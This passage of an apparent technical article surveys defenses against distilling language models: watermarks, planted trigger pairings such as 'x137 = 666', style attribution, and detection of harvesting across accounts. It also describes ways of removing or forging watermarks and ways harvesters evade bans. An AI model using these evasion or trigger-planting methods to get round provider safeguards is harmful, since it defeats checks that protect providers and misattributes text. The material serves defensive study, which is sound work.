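To avoid computing this product for every token, the researchers assume that training moves each logit independently and by a similar amount, which is exactly true if only the proxy's last layer is trained. After they drop a constant that doesn't affect sampling, the push on each token's logit is

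Δ(v) = q(v)(1 − L) if v is green, and −q(v)L if v is red.

The software multiplies this by a strength λ. It runs the proxy only once per token, whereas antidistillation sampling runs two altered copies. The table compares the pushes for three tokens before they are multiplied by δ or λ. Here L is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70.

| Token | Proxy's probability | List | Green-list watermark | Antidistillation fingerprinting |
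|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | Green | +1 | +0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | Red | 0 | −0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | Green | +1 | +0.03 |

The green-list watermark boosts tokens A and C equally. Fingerprinting boosts A six times as much as C because the student is more likely to write A. Fingerprinting barely boosts a very unlikely green token, which helps keep out the unrelated words that antidistillation sampling sometimes inserts.

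The main experiments used the same 7-billion-parameter teacher that Savani and colleagues used, with γ = 0.5. When the teacher was equally accurate on GSM8K under both methods, the typical p-value was 0.09 with the green-list watermark and 0.01 with fingerprinting. Fingerprinting also gave a better tradeoff between detection and quality in conversation and programming.

The researchers then trained 100 students on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. They tested each student through a simulated API, without access to its training data, and the student was a different model from the proxy. With the threshold set low enough to avoid any false alarms, fingerprinting identified 55% of the marked students and the green-list watermark identified 24%. Because only 100 students trained on unmarked text were tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

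In that test, the watermark lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 66–67%, compared with the roughly 90% that Savani and colleagues measured for the same teacher without a defense. Even so, 45% of the marked students went undetected. Milder settings make the text more usable but weaken the trace. Even at a setting where the teacher scored about 80%, the green-list watermark changed "yesterday" to "last Saturday" in one solution.

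Fingerprinting's advantage also depends on whether the provider has the student's exact training text. If it does, both methods leave a strong trace, and fingerprinting does no better overall when the student differs from the proxy.

Xu and colleagues suggest using the fingerprint only on suspicious requests, so that most customers still get responses of the original quality. The student would then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. In tests, the trace weakened as the marked share fell. When that share was small, neither method left much of a trace, even though the marked responses came from a teacher that was only about 50% accurate.

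### Reasoning traces and grades

Long reasoning traces give a watermark more tokens to act on than short answers do, although calculations leave the teacher little choice of words. *TextSeal* (2026) tested students trained on traces that a teacher had written with one of three watermarks, including Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, or with none. The researchers checked the students' predictions for the watermark. All the students improved by 10% to 15% on GSM8K, and the watermarks did not significantly affect the gains. A distiller would therefore see no sign of the watermark when comparing students' test scores.

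A distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's work, so there is no teacher text to watermark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the watermark in the grades instead. A student trained on them learns to prefer certain forms of answer and ways of solving problems, according to a code that the provider can later test for. The student picks up these preferences without seeing any of the teacher's solutions, and also shows them on problems outside the training data.

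However, if the code favors one valid solution over another, honest customers who use the teacher as a judge receive slightly biased grades too.

### Removing the watermark

Distillers can unintentionally weaken the trace by mixing the teacher's text with other data. Sander and colleagues found that a provider with the student's weights but no logs could find strong evidence of the watermark when 5% of the training data carried it, but with only API access the provider needed about 10%. Using several teachers also dilutes each one's watermark.

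Further training weakens the trace too. Sander and colleagues trained a student on data that was 10% marked, then on human-written text. The p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is weaker but still strong evidence. Gu and colleagues found that students deliberately trained to write marked text lost the ability after further training on ordinary text. *Radioactive Feedback* reports that its watermark remained detectable after continued training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further.

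These results don't show how much of a text watermark would survive a long run of reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers wouldn't directly remove the student's bias toward green words, because it wouldn't depend on word color, but the student's wording could change for other reasons. A provider that wants to rely on radioactivity should test students after this stage.

Paraphrasing the teacher's outputs before training replaces the watermarked wording. Pan and colleagues found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that paraphrasing aimed at the watermark removed the inherited trace. They also neutralized the trace after training by correcting the student's probabilities as it generated text. This second method took little computation and preserved more of what the student had learned.

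Both methods have drawbacks. Paraphrasing requires another model to process the whole dataset, and that model's mistakes can make the data worse. Neutralization hides the bias only during generation and leaves it in the student's weights. If the distiller publishes the weights, the provider can expose the bias by running the model without the correction. Neutralization therefore suits a company that offers its student only through an API.

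Some distillers would remove much of the watermark unintentionally. Anyone who rebuilds hidden reasoning from a summary, as Zhang and colleagues did, trains the student on reasoning that another model wrote. The student can then pick up the teacher's watermark only from the final answers or from wording that the other model copies from the summaries. A provider that hides its model's reasoning should therefore expect a weaker watermark in the student.

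### What a positive test proves

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* criticizes watermarks based on token statistics because false alarms give a distiller "plausible deniability". This criticism is fair when the p-value is 0.01, since a provider that tests 100 innocent models at that threshold should expect to accuse one of them. It is much less convincing when the p-value is 10⁻¹⁰ and the test handles repetitions properly. The next kind of defense uses a planted trigger, so the student shows its mark only on a chosen input.

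A very low p-value rules out chance, but it doesn't establish that the developer distilled the teacher. People publish AI-written text on the web, and developers may collect it. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT to do their paid tasks, so a company that pays for human writing may train on a model's outputs without knowing it. A developer may also buy a dataset from someone who collected the teacher's outputs.

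A larger test can make this problem worse, because it detects smaller traces. A model with 25.2% green tokens reaches z = 4 after 750,000 tokens, although it may have had only slight exposure to the teacher. The p-value depends on both the size of the bias and the number of tokens scored, so a provider should also report the share of green tokens and compare it with the share in students trained on known amounts of marked text.

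An attacker could also forge the watermark. *DITTO* (2025) shows that an attacker can train a student on watermarked text, estimate the bias the student inherited, and transfer that bias to another model. That model's text then appears to come from the original teacher, so the attacker could attribute harmful text to the teacher's provider. If a developer trained on the forged text, a radioactivity test could also falsely indicate that the developer had distilled the teacher.

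Making a watermark harder to remove conflicts with making it harder to forge. A watermark that a student model learns easily gives the provider better evidence of distillation, but also gives a forger a clearer pattern to copy. Other records, such as account activity or payments, can strengthen an accusation, because forging text doesn't make the accused developer appear as one of the provider's customers.

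### Watermarks already in use

Several large providers now watermark text, mainly to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires them to make AI-generated text identifiable by machines. According to the law firm Bristows, the requirement took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems, and older ones had until December 2.

Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* notes that Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of the same method. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude models launched since August 2 carry the watermark worldwide, including through the API, and that Anthropic is working to add it to older models. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that by November 8, Anthropic listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 among the marked models.

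OpenAI's watermarking system, textGrain, covers ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in the European Union, and API customers anywhere can choose to turn it on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). It is a poor defense against distillation because distillers who collect text through the API have no reason to turn it on. Anthropic's broader coverage is more useful, but it came too late for the campaigns that the company reported through July, so the text collected in them carries no watermark that Anthropic could now find in a student model.

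SynthID-Text draws several candidates from the teacher's own probabilities and runs a tournament among them, rather than adding a fixed bias to green tokens. A key and the preceding tokens determine which candidates win. Suppose "big" and "large" each have a probability of 50%, the key favors "big" after the preceding tokens, and the software draws two candidates. "Big" loses only if both draws are "large", so its probability rises to 75%. After different tokens, the key may favor "large". Averaged over many keys, the method preserves the teacher's probabilities. With one fixed key, however, the same words are always favored after the same preceding tokens, and a student can learn that pattern.

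The effect of watermarking on quality seems small. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. When Google DeepMind used the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic, users' ratings did not change significantly. However, Desyatirikov cites studies of various watermarks that found worse performance on later tasks and weaker instruction following. A provider should therefore test its own version on difficult work as well as ordinary conversation.

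A mild watermark can preserve quality partly because it has little effect where exact wording matters. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark, since changing a token can break a program. Factual passages also carry less of it. This protects customers, but it also weakens the watermark in coding data, which distillers particularly want.

It is unknown how strongly student models inherit Claude's watermark. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the window length, and in Sander and colleagues' experiment the trace nearly disappeared with windows of four tokens. Desyatirikov found signs that several Claude models share a key. In one test of word choice after different strings of digits, Claude Sonnet 5's preferences varied by 12 percentage points in September and 47 in November, after Anthropic had listed it as watermarked. The new pattern closely matched that of Claude Fable 5.1.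 This evidence is suggestive at best, because Haiku 4.5 showed no clear change and an unwatermarked Qwen model varied by as much as 59 points.

If several Claude models shared a watermark key, a student could learn the same pattern from all of them, which should make the trace stronger. Sharing the key would also give a forger more text to study. Replacing it regularly would limit forgery, but less training text would be marked with each key, and the provider would have to test a suspect model for every key.

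Anthropic plans to offer an API that detects its watermark, while OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first. Readers need some way to check a text, but an open detector would also let distillers check whether their cleaned data still carries the watermark. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the user or organization, so linking a student model that carries the watermark to particular accounts requires other evidence.

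## Planted triggers and other fingerprints of the teacher

A statistical watermark spreads its signal over thousands of words, so a provider needs a lot of text from a suspect model to find it. It can detect a planted trigger with only a few questions. The provider adds a meaningless statement such as "x137 = 666" to some of the teacher's outputs. A student trained on those outputs learns to complete "x137 =" with "666", which other models are unlikely to do.

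### Planting a pairing and testing for it

Xinhang Ma and colleagues tested this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. The teacher solved each problem as usual, and then a second model rewrote 10% of the reasoning traces. It was instructed to keep the logical steps and the answer, and to add the trigger "x137 =" with its target, "666", somewhere inconspicuous. To test a suspect model, the provider sends it a few queries containing the trigger and checks the responses for the target.

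The researchers trained three student models on GSM8K math problems. A single query almost always revealed the mark in Llama-3.1-8B. Five queries detected it in 98% of tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 55% on Llama-3.2-3B, where 20 queries raised the rate to 99%. These figures roughly fit a test that needs only one match. If a student gives the target on 15% of queries, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56% with 5 queries and 1 − 0.85²⁰ = 96% with 20.

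Before distillation, the same models almost never gave the target. The worst result was 2 false alarms in 100 tests of Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 queries per test. The number 666 is familiar enough that a model might guess it, so a long random target would be safer. All the false-alarm tests used the same three undistilled models, so the near-zero rates may not hold for other models that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs.

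Ma and colleagues also tried meaningful pairings. In one, the student learned to answer "Canada Goose" when asked who its teacher was, and in another, to answer "Yes" when asked if it was distilled from watermarked outputs. Five queries were enough in nearly every case, but "Yes" would be poor evidence for an accusation because a model that wasn't distilled from those outputs could easily give the same answer.

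### Earlier schemes based on word choice

Older marks relied on the teacher's choice of words. In 2022, Xuanli He and colleagues proposed replacing certain words with synonyms selected by a hash function. In the version that Ma and colleagues tested, each word had two possible substitutes, and the test assumed that an unmarked model would use the selected word one time in three. But synonyms are not equally common in ordinary English. If people already prefer the selected word 60% of the time, an unmarked model will use it about 60 times in 100 instead of 33. That gives z = 5.7, which would falsely indicate that the model was distilled from the teacher.

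In 2023, Zhao, Wang and Li instead divided the vocabulary into two groups and varied the balance between them in a wave with a secret frequency. The provider later searches the student's outputs for that frequency.

The table compares these schemes with the green-list watermark and with Virus Infection Attack, a 2025 method that inserts a message next to common phrases. The ranges cover the three students, and all figures are percentages. The teacher scored 88.8% without a mark.

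| Method | Teacher's accuracy | Detected, 5 queries | Detected, 20 queries | False alarms, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (2022) | 88.8 | 94–99 | 100 | 99–100 |
| Secret wave (2023) | 69.0 | 1 | 4–8 | 7–16 |
| Green-list watermark | 71.2 | 0–39 | 0–88 | 0–1 |
| Virus Infection Attack | 88.8 | 27–84 | 52–100 | 0–2 |
| Pairing added by rewriting | 91.0 | 55–100 | 99–100 | 0–2 |

The synonym scheme flagged nearly every model as distilled, probably for the reason above. The comparison is unfair to the green-list watermark, though, because twenty math solutions contain perhaps several thousand tokens, while Sander and colleagues scored between 10,000 and 600,000 to find the same kind of watermark in a student. A planted pairing needs far fewer queries, but a provider that can send thousands may not need that advantage.

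### Removing the pairing

Ma and colleagues tried three ways of removing the mark. It stayed detectable each time, while the student models lost between 22 and 57 points on GSM8K. The researchers conclude that any processing strong enough to remove the mark also destroys the reasoning the distiller wanted.

But the attacks were crude. One deleted the text around every equals sign, which removes most of the arithmetic from a math solution. It should have deleted the planted equation too, so it is unclear how the student still learned it. Perhaps the rewriting model sometimes stated the pairing in words. Another attack used an older paraphrasing program. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests of a different defense, a program of that kind also failed, but a general-purpose model succeeded. Ma and colleagues did not test a general-purpose model, which might well drop an equation unrelated to the problem.

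The experiments assume that the distiller doesn't know the pairing. But if 10% of traces carry it, a set of 10,000 contains about 1,000 copies of the same irrelevant statement, which makes it easier to notice. A provider could reduce this risk by using many pairings, with fewer copies of each. The experiments don't show how few copies a student needs to learn a pairing.

They also don't show what happens when training continues, because Ma and colleagues tested their students straight after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on math problems would rarely involve the trigger, so it would do little to change the pairing directly. Fine-tuning on a large amount of other text could still weaken it.

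When a distiller offers its student model only through an API, the provider reveals a planted trigger by testing for it. The distiller can then block the telltale response, so it makes sense for the provider to keep some trigger-response pairs in reserve. The provider also needs a dated record of these pairs. Without one, the accused developer can claim that the provider chose them after seeing the student's responses.

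### Marks that users notice

If a tenth of traces contain the pairing, a customer who reads 20 of them has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. The pairing doesn't change the answer, but someone checking a proof has to work out whether the strange line matters, and software that extracts values from the trace could pick up a false one. A provider that hides its model's reasoning would have to put the pairing in the summary or the answer, and a stray statement could do real damage if the answer is a program or a contract.

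Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, tried to plant a more natural habit. A hidden instruction made the teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, end its responses with a follow-up question. Without any such instruction, Gemma students did the same at 89% of the teacher's rate, OLMo students at 81% and Qwen students at 45%. The habit was still measurable when only about 20% of the training responses ended with such a question.

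In a study with 20 people, average ratings of marked and unmarked responses differed by at most 0.22 of a step. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A follow-up question is much weaker evidence than a random pairing, since any developer might train an assistant to ask one. Yang and colleagues tested paraphrasing the users' prompts but not the teacher's responses, which a distiller would be more likely to rewrite.

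### Models that give another model's name

Students can also pick up marks that nobody planted. The most conspicuous is introducing themselves as a different model. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Berczi and Kim (2026) studied reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 did this. Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 tries, according to RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026). The behavior stopped on July 20, which suggests Moonshot changed something on its servers. Berczi and Kim caution that none of their cases proves distillation.

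*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, found that more than a third claimed to be another model at least once. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one prompt by saying it was ChatGPT and another by saying DeepSeek had developed it. A commenter adds that models trained on text from before 2022 may call themselves Siri or Alexa, and nobody treats that as a sign of distillation.

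The likely source is public web text, which contains many conversations with well-known assistants. Zhong investigated this in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, using OLMo-3-32B, an open model whose training text researchers can search. That text contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT. The base model, before any training as an assistant, identified as GPT in 25.6% of responses. The rate rose to 45.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 answers written by people. Learning to behave like an assistant was apparently enough to make the model adopt the best-known assistant's name.

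Distillation also changed what the model called itself. Zhong fine-tuned the same base model on 1,000 everyday answers from a teacher, after removing those that mentioned AI models or companies. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the student called itself GPT 70.5% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4, it called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. The student seems to have used the name usually associated with the teacher's writing style. Rewriting Claude's answers in a "caveman" style removed nearly all of the effect in two of three other models.

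Style may not fully explain which model a student claims to be. *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* reports that students trained on one model's imitation of another picked up the imitated style but tended to identify as the model that wrote the text. The researchers are less sure why this happens.

The name a model gives for itself, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence about whether it was distilled. Training OLMo on GPT-5.5's answers barely changed the name it gave, so a student can learn from a teacher without adopting its identity. Ordinary training that teaches a model its developer's brand name can also hide a name it picked up from the teacher.

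More elaborate questioning still has these problems. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used adversarial prompts to make models reveal other identities, and compared the models' responses. It concluded that most were highly distilled, with exceptions including Claude and Gemini. But some of the prompts involved role-play, which could produce a false name. *STEMMA* (2026) looks for inconsistencies in a model's identity without asking about it directly, but web text could also cause these inconsistencies.

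### Likeness in style

Sentence structure may be a better clue to the teacher than a name. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOUT, which compares a suspect model's answers with those of several candidate teachers to the same prompts. SCOUT replaces every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five of these tags. This removes most of the subject matter and leaves patterns of grammar. SCOUT then discards the patterns that vary least between candidates and measures the suspect's average distance from each candidate's profile.

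A small distance isn't enough, because some candidates write in a way that resembles everyone. SCOUT therefore calculates

Z = (suspect's distance from the candidate − other candidates' average distance from it) / the usual spread of those distances.

SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest Z as the most likely teacher. If the suspect is 0.30 from candidate A, and the other candidates average 0.40 with a spread of 0.05, then Z is −2. If the suspect is 0.28 from candidate B, and the others average 0.30 with a spread of 0.04, then Z is only −0.5. SCOUT would therefore choose A, even though B is closer to the suspect.

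Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek's R1. All twelve had gone through more training, in most cases reinforcement learning or a similar method. SCOUT picked R1 from ten candidates for all twelve, and did not pick it for the two original models that had never learned from R1. With only five conversation prompts, it still identified R1 for an average of 11.7 of the twelve. Unplanned traces of a teacher can thus survive further training, which tests of planted traces often leave out.

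In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates to test whether SCOUT would wrongly identify another candidate. It identified none for either of two groups of 19 students, but with so few students, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 10%. Identifying the exact teacher became much harder when the candidates included close relatives, such as successive versions of one model.

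Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had leading models guess who wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The three most accurate models named the right company for at least 97% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT.

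The guesser may have chosen a familiar company only because it didn't know the newer models. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, recognized 93% of texts by the older Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot's, but its training data ended in June, before Kimi K3 came out. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the open-weight texts attributed to Claude. They consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 exceptions, because the guessers' explanations mention specific habits of Claude's, such as dry wit and dashes with spaces around them, far more often for these two than for earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift. This is reasonable evidence that Claude influenced the two models, but it doesn't show whether their developers deliberately collected Claude's outputs or the models picked up its style from the growing amount of Claude's text on the web.

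Two models can independently make the same error, just as they can reach the same right answer. If each chooses at random among three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time, and more often if the same mistake is common online. An investigator would have to check whether the suspect agrees with the teacher more often than unrelated models do, much as SCOUT does for grammar.

### What a positive test proves

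A match with a long random pairing is good evidence that the teacher's text reached the student's training data. As with a statistical watermark, though, the developer may have built on someone else's student rather than collected that text itself. In Jang and colleagues' test, ten of the twelve descendants of R1's students received no further R1 responses in their later training. SCOUT correctly named R1 as their teacher, but it would have been wrong to accuse their developers of harvesting R1's outputs. A provider could at least link the student to a particular source by planting a different pairing for each suspected account.

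The match also doesn't measure how much text the distiller used or what the student gained, because a student might learn the pairing from a small part of its data, and the pairing teaches no useful skill. Anthropic's February counts of accounts and exchanges cover who collected the outputs and how many, but they cannot show that a student trained on those outputs.

A test that fails to detect a teacher is only weak evidence that the teacher wasn't used. Jang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tested. They advise checking any attribution against other evidence.

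Testing for a planted pairing requires only text from the suspect model, while SCOUT also needs text from the candidate teachers. Another method, DistillDetect, compares the suspect's token probabilities with those of an earlier version. On math prompts, it identified all twelve descendants when the earlier version came from before distillation, but three when that version had already learned from R1. An outside investigator may not have the version from before distillation. Testing is easier when the weights are public, because the developer can't alter a copy that someone has already downloaded. Kimi K3's answers through Moonshot's servers, by contrast, apparently changed within days.

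*Watermark Basins* (2026) notes that detection "acts after the fact". The student has to be trained before anyone can test it, and if its weights are public, others may already have copied it. A provider can use the result to support a ban or a lawsuit, but it can't remove what the student has learned.

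## Detecting bulk harvesting across requests and accounts

A provider that detects harvesting in progress can close the accounts before they collect enough text to train a student model. But the purpose of a single request is rarely clear, so Javaheri and colleagues distinguish response-level defenses, which act on one request at a time, from batch-level defenses, which judge many related requests together.

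### Measuring the distance between queries

Researchers first worked on this problem for image classifiers. An early way to copy a classifier was to take a few real images, make many slightly altered versions of each, and send them all to see where the answer changed. Ordinary customers have little reason to send long runs of near-duplicates. In 2019, Juuti and colleagues built PRADA to detect these runs.

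For each new image, PRADA looks up the same customer's earlier images to which the classifier gave the same label. It records d, the distance from the new image to the nearest of these. Once it has enough distances, it checks whether they follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, using the Shapiro–Wilk statistic

W = (Σ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)².

Here d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their average, and the constants aᵢ reflect the spacing expected in a sorted normal sample. W is close to 1 for a normal sample and lower for other distributions. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold that the provider sets using ordinary traffic.

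The distances between ordinary customers' queries roughly followed a normal distribution, whereas attacks added a spike of small, similar distances. On classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs, PRADA detected every extraction attack known at the time with no false alarms.

PRADA fails when the queries look natural. In 2019, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied classifiers using ordinary photographs, which don't produce the spike PRADA looks for. PRADA also keeps a separate record for each account, so it never compares near-duplicates that arrive through different accounts. A distiller who spreads 100,000 queries evenly over 2,000 accounts sends only 50 from each.

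Later detectors fixed some of these weaknesses. SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) uses a neural network trained to recognize modified copies of an image, and closes accounts that send too many pairs of similar images. It made extraction 3.8 to 16 times as expensive for attackers who adapted to it. VarDetect (Pal and colleagues, 2021) compares the distribution of a customer's queries with that of the data the classifier was built for.

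Neither approach is easy to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no narrow range of expected inputs. Legitimate traffic also contains many near-duplicate prompts, such as those from agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step.

### Finding related prompts

For language models, it is more useful to check whether many accounts are sending variations of the same prompt. Anthropic gives an example prompt, modeled on real traffic, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". The prompt is harmless on its own, but in a campaign, hundreds of accounts together send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

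Comparing every prompt with every other would take far too long, but search engines solved a similar problem decades ago with a technique called MinHash. The software splits each prompt into short overlapping phrases. The similarity of two prompts, J, is the number of phrases they share divided by the number that appear in either. MinHash gives every prompt a list of short codes, built so that two prompts agree on any one code with probability J. If the software sorts the codes into b groups of r and looks for prompts that agree on a whole group, it finds a pair with probability

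1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

With 20 groups of five codes, the method finds 99.96% of pairs of prompts with a similarity of 0.8 but only 0.6% of pairs with a similarity of 0.2. It looks up matches in a table, so it stays manageable even with hundreds of millions of prompts.

A distiller can have another model reword each prompt so that the prompts share less text. At a similarity of 0.4, the same search finds only 19% of pairs. The provider then has to compare meanings, for instance by converting each prompt into an embedding and grouping prompts whose embeddings are close together.

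Clio, a system that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, does something similar. A model summarizes each conversation without identifying details, and the software groups the summaries by meaning. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The coordinated abuse was visible across the conversations, though no single one broke the company's rules.

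Honest customers can also form such groups. Thousands of programmers may use the same coding tool, which opens every conversation with the same long instructions. If the provider doesn't recognize and discount these instructions, the largest group it flags as a harvesting campaign will be the users of a popular product.

It is unknown how well the deployed systems handle this. Anthropic mentions several classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools that detect coordination between accounts, but has not published their designs or error rates.

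### Charging suspicious users in computation

A provider that suspects a customer but isn't sure can make the customer's computer do more work for each further answer. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic and colleagues proposed making users solve a puzzle before they can read each prediction. The user's computer has to find a number that, when hashed with the query, gives a result starting with b zeros in binary. There is no known shortcut, so this takes 2ᵇ tries on average, while the provider can check the solution with one hash. Twenty zeros take about a million tries, and seven more zeros multiply that by 128.

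The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much the user's queries reveal. To estimate this, the provider trains a group of models on separate parts of its data. An answer reveals little about any one part when the models agree on it, and more when they disagree. The software adds up this measure over a user's queries and makes the puzzles harder the further the total exceeds a typical user's. In tests on image classifiers, the attackers' computation rose by up to 100 times, while an ordinary user's at most doubled.

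The idea is less suited to language models. Training a group of separate models is impractical at that scale, and a distiller who asks natural questions may not reveal an excess. The distiller can also reset the total by opening new accounts.

Requiring proof-of-work for each request would not deter a large company. If every one of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had required 100 seconds on one processor core, the whole campaign would have cost about $170,000 more, at four cents per core-hour. Proof-of-work could still be useful against accounts that run on free credits or stolen cards, which higher prices would not deter. But it would delay an honest user with an old phone much more than a distiller with a data center.

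### Signals from accounts

Providers also look at how customers sign up, pay and use the service. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic took this as a sign that the operators were balancing the load across accounts, which gets more requests through and makes each account less conspicuous.

A new account that runs at its maximum from the first day is also suspicious, as is usage that doesn't fit the subscription. For example, an account on a personal plan that sends requests day and night probably doesn't serve one person.

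Each of these signals is weak because many honest customers show it. They become stronger in combination. For each signal, the provider can estimate how much more common it is among harvesting clusters of accounts than among honest ones. If the signals are independent, it can multiply these ratios:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

The table uses invented figures and starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 that a given cluster is harvesting.

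| Signal | Harvesting clusters that show it | Honest clusters that show it | Ratio | Probability of harvesting so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt template | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.8% |
| Synchronized timing | 60% | 6% | 10 | 7.4% |
| Shared payment method | 50% | 10% | 5 | 29% |
| New accounts at maximum use | 60% | 4% | 15 | 86% |

No signal alone would justify a ban, but all four together make harvesting likely. Even so, one in seven such clusters would be honest.

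The number of accounts matters as well. Suppose 2% of honest new accounts run at their maximum in the first week. Among 50 unrelated honest new accounts, the provider should expect one to do so, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 20 million.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that honest accounts are unrelated. A start-up that runs one program through 50 accounts will use the same template, schedule and company card for all of them, so these signals have a single innocent cause. If the first three rows of the table have a combined ratio of 10 instead of 400, the final probability falls from 86% to 13%. The provider therefore needs to know what clusters of accounts from honest companies look like.

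### Bans

In October, Anthropic reported that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation. According to 许, it stopped some of them less than two hours after they began. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in a typical week, sometimes tens of thousands, and removes whole networks at once. The pace rose markedly over the summer.

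These counts are hard to interpret because more bans could mean that detection has improved or that distillers have opened more accounts. After Anthropic banned one set of accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

A better measure is how much text an account yields before the provider closes it. The cost of setting up an account, divided by the number of exchanges it yields, is added to the normal price of each exchange. In the campaign that Anthropic reported to the US senators in June, 25,000 accounts produced nearly 29 million exchanges, or about 1,160 each. At an assumed $20 per account, that adds 1.7 cents per exchange and $500,000 in total. If faster bans had reduced the yield to 100 exchanges per account, the same harvest would have required 290,000 accounts and $5.8 million. A large company could still pay that, but it would have trouble finding so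 many convincing identities.

A July attack on OpenAI shows how thinly distillers can spread their requests across accounts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company traced low-level activity back to July 1. On July 24 and 25, it saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fit the same extraction pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

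That is an average of four matching requests per user over the two days. A detector like PRADA would have had almost no requests to test in any one account, so OpenAI could only have recognized the pattern by comparing accounts. The volume was far smaller than in the campaigns against Claude. But these requests targeted hidden reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues' student model learned from only about 10,000 traces. OpenAI has not published how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded.

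Besides closing the accounts, OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw that had let users carry encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another. Outside researchers had reported a similar flaw in August, after the campaign.

### Who was behind the accounts

Finding a coordinated network doesn't establish who runs it or why. A company that tests AI models might also send thousands of prompts from one template. Anthropic attributed its February cases with "high confidence" using IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure details and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

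The evidence varies in strength. Anthropic says that it used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Such matches would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine them. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the lab's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, the accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller would do this, but so would many customers who want the best available model.

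Anthropic describes these kinds of evidence but does not publish the evidence. OpenAI disclosed even less about the July activity. It said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" and that it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that the company gave no technical basis for this and declined to share more "for security reasons".

Some secrecy is reasonable, because distillers could learn what to change from a published list of clues. But secrecy also means outsiders have to trust the accuser, which competes with the accused. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, was careful to describe Anthropic's 16 million exchanges as ones the company "judged to be distillation attempts". A network's total may also include other people's traffic, since distillers often buy access from services with many customers.

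### How harvesting stays hidden

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The laboratories therefore go through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, with no central account whose closure would shut down the rest.

These resellers also mix harvesting with unrelated customers' requests. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes up 10% of ordinary requests and 50% of a distiller's. If an account's share of these prompts exceeds 10% by e, the provider can distinguish it from chance by four standard deviations after about

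n = 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / e²

requests. For an account that does nothing but harvest, e is 0.4 and n is about 9. If only a tenth of its traffic is harvesting, e is 0.04 and n rises to 900. The accounts in Anthropic's February cases averaged only about 670 exchanges. Two of them together would be enough for this test, provided that Anthropic already knew they belonged together.

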